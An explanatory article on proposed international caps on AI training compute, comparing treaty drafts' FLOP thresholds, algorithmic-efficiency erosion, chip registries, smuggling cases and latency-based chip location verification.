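# International limits on AI training compute and their effect on algorithmic progress

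## Training compute, AI chips and algorithmic efficiency

International limits on AI training compute are proposed agreements under which states would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model and track the specialised chips that supply it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The argument for a cap is that, over the past decade, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so limiting compute should also roughly limit capability. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for agreements on advanced AI and found that they rely on largely the same measures, most of them aimed at hardware.

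Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on training compute allows stronger models over time. How much this weakens the limit, and whether the limit itself slows the search for such methods, depends on the arithmetic of training and the properties of AI chips.

### Counting the operations

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a computer takes a stretch of text split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). It calculates the model's prediction for each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Almost all of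 the work is multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

A short formula gives the approximate total for a language model. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (counting text again each time the developer reuses it), then

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's public database of AI models, shows why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four.

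For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI publishes.

The formula is a rule of thumb. It gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models still follow, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which hold many parameters but require almost no arithmetic. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters act on any one token. For these models, N must count only the active parameters.

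The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second; FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (a processor built for the calculations of AI training and use), has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In large training runs, chips typically achieve 30 to 50% of their peak because they spend much of the time waiting for memory or for data from other chips.

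Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours to train. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch's own figure of 5 × 10²⁶. The same training would take about 28,000 years on one H100, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 of them.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit how many operations an actor may perform in a given period, from hardware caps, which limit the combined speed of the chips it may own and use. An actor under a hardware cap can still perform more operations by running its chips for longer, but this helps little at small scales. Eight H100s running all year at 40% of peak perform about 10²³ FLOP, and would take roughly two centuries to match the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released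 in 2023.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site now known, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

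### The size of known training runs

The figures below show how much compute was used to train a few models. They are Epoch AI's, except the one for GPT-2, which is derived from a comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. According to the article, 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to train GPT-2 a million times.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
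|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | Google, 2017 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Count of operations, layer by layer |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | about 10²¹ | Comparison with a larger run |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training tokens |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements about hardware |

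These numbers vary considerably in quality. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning that the 90% confidence interval runs from about a thirtieth of the stated value to thirty times it. The Grok 4 figure is based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

There are only guesses, not public estimates of even this quality, for the closed frontier models of 2026 (the most advanced systems, whose developers keep the weights private). *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, but undisclosed runs may have been larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language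 models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A laboratory that had kept to that trend since Grok 4's release in July 2025 would by now have trained a model with well over 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement that set limits in FLOP would need developers to provide figures that many of them currently keep secret.

A cap on training compute must also specify which operations count. In pre-training, the stage described so far, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model using smaller sets of examples, human ratings of its answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted according to its scores. Post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training, but Barnett points out that this may change as developers do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database records compute for later fine-tuning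 separately from the main training figure. A treaty that capped only the main figure would leave a growing share of training outside the cap.

Inference, or running a finished model, needs only the forward calculation, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1-405B therefore uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces, and the compute that trained it would be enough to generate about 47 trillion tokens. Using more compute at inference can also improve a model's results. Running many copies of a model to generate candidate answers and then choosing among them gives better results than taking the first answer. So a cap on training compute does not fully determine what a user can get out of the model.

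### Why policy fixes on compute

Compute, data and algorithms are the three technical inputs to a model, and all three depend on skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the most developed argument for regulating compute in particular. The argument is based on four properties of the hardware.

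Large clusters are hard to hide because they need buildings the size of several football fields, heavy cooling, permits and a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw around 10 megawatts. However, an image of a data centre does not show what its chips are calculating, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Builders could in principle put a facility underground or inside another industrial plant.

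The owner of a chip can also refuse to let anyone else use it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. But once researchers have published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. To show how difficult algorithms are to govern, Sastry and colleagues cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The efficiency gains that erode a compute cap are also algorithms, so they are difficult to govern too.

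Compute is also easy to quantify, unlike the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has measurable specifications for speed, memory and communication.

The last property is that very few firms can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips require. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Among chip designers, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A newcomer could not quickly replace any of these suppliers. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Stanford HAI finds that almost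 all AI computing power still depends on chips made by TSMC, though Sastry and colleagues caution that the supply chain could become less concentrated over time.

Governments could instead regulate what people do with finished models, which is how most product law works. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but consider them inadequate alone against the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or the developer's own staff might pass the weights on. Training the model, by contrast, takes a large, visible cluster. This argument seems right, but only while dangerous capabilities need a large cluster. The same paper lists algorithmic progress among the factors that could undermine compute governance.

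### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The improvement may be in the network's design, the choice and preparation of data, or the procedure that adjusts the parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

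Researchers usually express the value of a single method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given performance. If an old training recipe needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3. Barnett takes this measure from Davidson and colleagues (2023).

Adding up all such gains since a reference year (multiplying them, strictly, and only where they do not overlap) gives an overall algorithmic efficiency, A. Effective compute, E, is then actual training compute, C, multiplied by that efficiency:

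E = A × C

Suppose that a developer may use 10²⁵ FLOP and that methods become ten times as efficient:

- Reference year: A = 1 and C = 10²⁵, so E = 10²⁵.
- Later year: A = 10 and C = 10²⁵, so E = 10²⁶.

The developer has stayed within the limit and has a model that would have taken ten times the compute in the reference year. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took 10²⁵ FLOP before, so anyone with a tenth of the hardware once needed can match the older capability. The equation is a simplification because it treats A as one number for every task and model size. A real method may help a great deal with mathematics and little with translation, or may help only in large training runs.

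The difference between C and E makes it harder for Epoch AI to infer undisclosed training compute from test scores, because the scores reflect both better methods and more operations. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, this technique gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technique is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this one case is only weak evidence that better methods inflate the estimates. But Epoch AI chose not to use it for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithmic progress would make the model's training compute look larger than it was.

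Some improvements let chips perform roughly the same number of operations in less time. FlashAttention, a 2022 technique, produces mathematically the same result as the standard calculation while moving less data in and out of memory. Such improvements directly benefit a developer under a hardware cap but are much less useful under a FLOP cap.

An international cap would limit C, but A might keep rising. Raising A also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* states that training-compute figures normally cover only the final version of a system, so they leave out these experiments. Barnett added up the compute for every model trained for the original Transformer paper and got 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for the Transformer itself. That total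 still omits any experiments the paper did not report. A cap tight enough to restrict such experiments might slow A along with C, while a looser cap would still allow them and give researchers a stronger reason to run them.

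## What the proposed agreements would limit

Almost every published draft would require states to ban training runs above a set amount of compute, and most would also require developers to get permission or accept monitoring above a lower amount. The ban thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the drafts also differ on whether anyone, even an international laboratory, may exceed them.

### The main drafts

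In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Member states would ban everyone else's large training runs, at first by requiring cloud-computing companies to block them. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Crossing a lower "Frontier Threshold", for which the paper gives no number, would bring audits and closer monitoring by national authorities.

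The laboratory would start with models of about GPT-4's ability, look for versions that people can understand and keep within bounds, and only then build anything more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that the laboratory might learn to get the same capability from a smaller network, and that anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models. They therefore propose vetting its research before sharing it, even with member states. The laboratory is meant to make the cap safe, but it could also produce some of the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. To counter such progress in general, they propose lowering the threshold over time.

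Later in 2023 Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty text for a global compute cap, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems above a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The ban would cover military and civilian systems, and possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would require states to withdraw GPT-4. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold in light of algorithmic progress.

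Miotti's next draft, *A Narrow Path* (2025), written with other co-authors, is much more permissive. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence from 10²⁵, so some runs that the 2023 treaty would have banned would not need a licence. It also limits hardware speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has the same training thresholds, but its speed limits are ten times higher. Both drafts include licences for developers and a way to shut chips down remotely.

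*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a single ban threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with no monitored band below it. It relies more on controlling chips, through limits on their production and export and a licence that each chip's built-in software would check.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty with no automatic ban. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This would interfere less with harmless models, but it depends on tests the paper describes as immature. The United Kingdom's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

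Their review also covers Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would prohibit anyone, including that laboratory, from training models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

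### The thresholds compared

The table gives the limits in each draft that specifies them. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures for Al Ramiah, Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*, and Scholefield and colleagues report those for Bilge.

| Draft | Training ban above (FLOP) | Lower band starts at (FLOP) | Speed ban above (FLOP/s) | Lower speed band starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 | 10²⁴, except for the one laboratory | No figure; audits and reporting | None | None |
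| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹; safeguards | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | 10²²; approval and monitoring | None | 16 H100-equivalents; monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³; joint laboratory only | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵; licence | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; licence |
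| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵; licence | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; licence |

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped a large part of the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. These include GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4, as well as models trained with much less compute, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). DeepSeek-V2, at 1.0 × 10²⁴, is at the threshold.

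At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B would become legal, while GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4 would remain banned. Bilge's upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would also ban Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under that limit, but the estimate is based on secondhand reports, so no outsider could be sure that the model complied.

No model with a published estimate exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, so the training bans in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's draft would not have stopped any of these models. GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4 would all have needed a licence.

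At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* is the peak speed of some 10,000 H100s, and the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in Aguirre's draft is that of 100,000. If the speed limit applies to the cluster that does the training, a developer would have needed almost three years to train Grok 4 under *A Narrow Path* and a little over three months under Aguirre's draft. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP at half of peak speed would take about six years under *A Narrow Path* and under eight months under Aguirre's draft. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore constrain developers long before its FLOP cap did.

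### How the Scher agreement would work

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting the number of operations used in training instead. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

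Under this proposal, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must first report the run to an international technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and each must approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, though the body may grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

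A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. Many existing models exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and have public weights, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits how far anyone may improve them, because it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. For Llama 3.1-405B, the limit is less than 1/300 of the compute used to train the original model. The limit applies to each run, so the inspectors who approve runs above 10²² FLOP would have to stop developers from splitting a large modification into several small ones.

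The agreement also covers hardware, because inspectors can only count the operations of chips they know about. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations and connections. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building would put the cluster over it. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring.

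An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Other states could join the Council later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

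In an emergency, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If the United States and China cannot agree to lower a threshold, it stays in place while better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained below it. Without their agreement, an emergency change could lower it for only thirty days. To reduce this problem, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

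The authors do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, and they sketch one possible sequence:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
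3. They negotiate the ban and test methods of verifying it, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it with those solutions in place.

The agreement has no end date, and the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues don't specify the exact conditions for lifting it. Their suggestions include several years of demonstrated success in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. The first three conditions call for judgements about research that nobody has done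 yet, so it is hard to say in advance what would satisfy them.

### What sixteen H100s can do

The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training on undeclared chips too slow to be useful. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. If 16 of them run at half that speed, their combined rate is

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The time to reach each threshold is therefore:

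- 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins: about two weeks.
- 10²³ FLOP, the limit on post-training: about five months.
- 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins: about four years.

These times halve if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training and calculate that the developer would reach the monitored threshold in 7.3 days and the ban in two years. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the shorter times apply to its legal limits.

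An undeclared cluster could easily do training that the agreement requires developers to report, but would need years to do training that it bans. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of unreported training because models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The more serious worry is that a group could combine several small clusters. The draft forbids networking clusters to get around the limit or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. It counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which makes it harder to spread one training run over many small sites.

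Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists usually spend. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because, according to the proposal, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. Even so, the proposal states that the limit might have to come down to eight H100s.

One commenter on the plan argued that a limit of 16 H100s was already too strict. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Since training on that scale had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. Under that limit, an actor whose methods were ten times as efficient as today's would still need about fifty years to match the largest existing models.

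One of the authors replied that the ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that the calculation should assume 8-bit training. The reply seems right. With 64 H100s, an actor could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, or six months with 8-bit numbers, which would give inspectors much less time to notice. The commenter's allowance for better algorithms is also small. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, methods become ten times as efficient in a little over two years. But the reply only shows that a 16-chip limit suits a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who thinks models on the scale of Grok 4 are safe enough will want a higher cap, which would justify a larger cluster limit.

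### Where to set the cap

Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap mainly because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would take. If the cap is too low, people lose useful technology for a while, but if it is too high, a developer might build something that nobody can control. They also want to stop development before dangerous models exist, because once a model can do serious harm when someone runs it, governments would have to police inference as well as training. The same would be true of an AI that could automate AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms to compensate for the limits on hardware.

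Their cap also allows for algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took three years to enter into force, developers could by then train models under it that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated training compute. Arms control agreements have also set limits below what states already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

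An agreement could start with a higher cap if governments revised it often, since they could lower it as methods improved, but frequent revision would also give them more occasions to disagree. Miotti and Wasil provide for a review at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

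A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also forbid models that have shown no sign of being catastrophic, including new general-purpose models at DeepSeek-V3's scale. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. National and regional rules have been far more lenient. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training above 10²⁶. Neither banned training above a set level of compute. The licensing bands in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's draft are closer to these rules, but a regulator could make the bands nearly as strict as a ban at 10²⁵ by refusing most licences.

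Some researchers doubt that any FLOP figure is a good guide to danger, since the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to add other measures, such as the number of parameters, the quality of the data or expected capabilities. These are harder to apply because there is no standard measure of data quality and nobody can predict capabilities before training. The objection is a good reason to review a threshold often, but it does not show how to set a better one.

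A high cap is also easier to enforce. To complete a training run in 100 days at half of peak speed, a developer needs about 230,000 H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP, 2,300 for 10²⁵ and 230 for 10²⁴. Many organisations could assemble the smallest of these clusters, but very few could assemble the largest, which would be very hard to hide. A low cap therefore gives more protection against unknown risks but requires inspectors to find much smaller facilities from the start. Under a high cap, inspectors would have to find them later, when better algorithms let smaller clusters produce the same models and governments have to lower the cap.

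## Finding and tracking the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be inside a "control regime", a set of inspections and technical checks that would detect and stop a violation. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every newly made chip goes into a monitored facility.
- Detecting hidden capacity: the authority finds the chips that already exist and brings them under monitoring.
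- Preventing escape: nobody uses chips in a monitored facility for forbidden training, which inspectors check by monitoring the chips' work.

Koopmanschap and Barten then sorted the policies in eight proposals by sub-problem. Four of the proposals are treaty drafts (Scher's, Al Ramiah's, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*), and the other four are studies of verification methods. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to be the first sub-problem to become unmanageable as the cap falls, but Aguirre's and Al Ramiah's drafts contain no measures for finding hidden facilities.

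### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors would record each new chip when TSMC or another manufacturer makes it. They would follow it through testing and packaging, where the manufacturer joins the processor to its memory, and confirm that it is installed in a monitored facility. A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that governments refuse most transfers of chips and chip-making equipment to places outside the regime, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track.

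They consider this sufficient today, because so few plants make frontier chips that governments could stop production entirely if tracking failed. Nobody can currently build a factory for such chips in secret. If the cap fell far enough for simpler chips to matter, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

Inspectors might not need to check every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes checking the location and owner of random samples, from manufacture until the chips are destroyed. Sampling works well against large diversions. If 1% of a million chips have gone missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But 230 chips would be enough to reach Scher's cap in 100 days, and inspectors would have to check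 about 13,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting a diversion that small.

The export records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the United States agency that enforces export controls, are currently the closest thing to a chip registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the firms that use them, but others go through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Once a reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia is not liable for what happens to them unless it knew of a planned diversion.

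Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of shipping documents as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge documents and hide who owns a company. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. They also suggest that auditors choose specific chips at random and ask their owners to send them back at short notice. An owner who had sold the chips illegally would struggle to comply.

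### How chips go missing

The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have already tested this kind of tracking. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes their usual method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

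Smugglers may also have fooled inspectors. In March 2026 United States prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the conspirators shipped the real servers before an inspection and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only reads serial numbers would miss the substitution, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works.

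A longer-running investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which became criminal. Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own inquiries into whether servers or chips that reached Malaysia went on to other countries.

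Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report alleging that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, trade data seen by the Financial Times show that Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips ended up in China. Indonesian police who raided another subsidiary reportedly found rows of server racks with the chips removed.

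Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed and a subsidiary in 2025, and has argued that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments. The American agencies have referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

If the allegations are true, the diversion continued after investigators had identified the company, requested the seller's records and visited its premises. American inspectors cannot freely search for smuggled chips in China, a weakness of export controls that a treaty might avoid. If the treaty included China, inspectors could search there too, and a smuggler would need a hidden site as well as a false trail, though a government that wanted to cheat could provide both.

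### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspections would matter less if a chip's location could be verified remotely. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. Most proposals instead involve timing a message to and from the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure in which a "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip over the internet and measures how long the reply takes. The chip authenticates its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves its identity.

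No signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d between chip and server must satisfy

d ≤ 100 × t km

Suppose an owner claims to keep a chip in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of Singapore. Southern China is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the possible area further.

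A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply rules out distant locations. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or on a congested network nearby. Network delays also limit precision. In one example, the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* takes a reply within 6 milliseconds to mean that the chip is within 100 km. That calculation assumes a network about six times slower than light in fibre. The physical limit for 6 milliseconds is 600 km, so someone with a faster connection than the server's operator expected could keep the chip more than 100 km away and still reply in time.

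Estimates of how precisely chips can be located in practice vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, gives about 50 miles. Either is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is what export controls mostly need, but a treaty inspector needs to know which building a chip is in. At a precision of 20 miles, an owner could move chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across the same city without the location check detecting it.

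A landmark very close to a chip could locate it much more precisely, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues. Inspectors could put one in each declared facility. The paper also warns that someone might extract a chip's secret key and use it in a device near the landmark, which would answer in the chip's place while the real chip ran elsewhere. To prevent this, the paper proposes stronger physical protection for the key. It also suggests that a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area, which would reveal less to foreign inspectors.

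The system would be cheap compared with the chips. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers. At about $25,000 each a year, the servers would cost at most about $12.5 million a year. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers.

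Experts disagree about how soon it could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that governments could introduce in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates two to four years.

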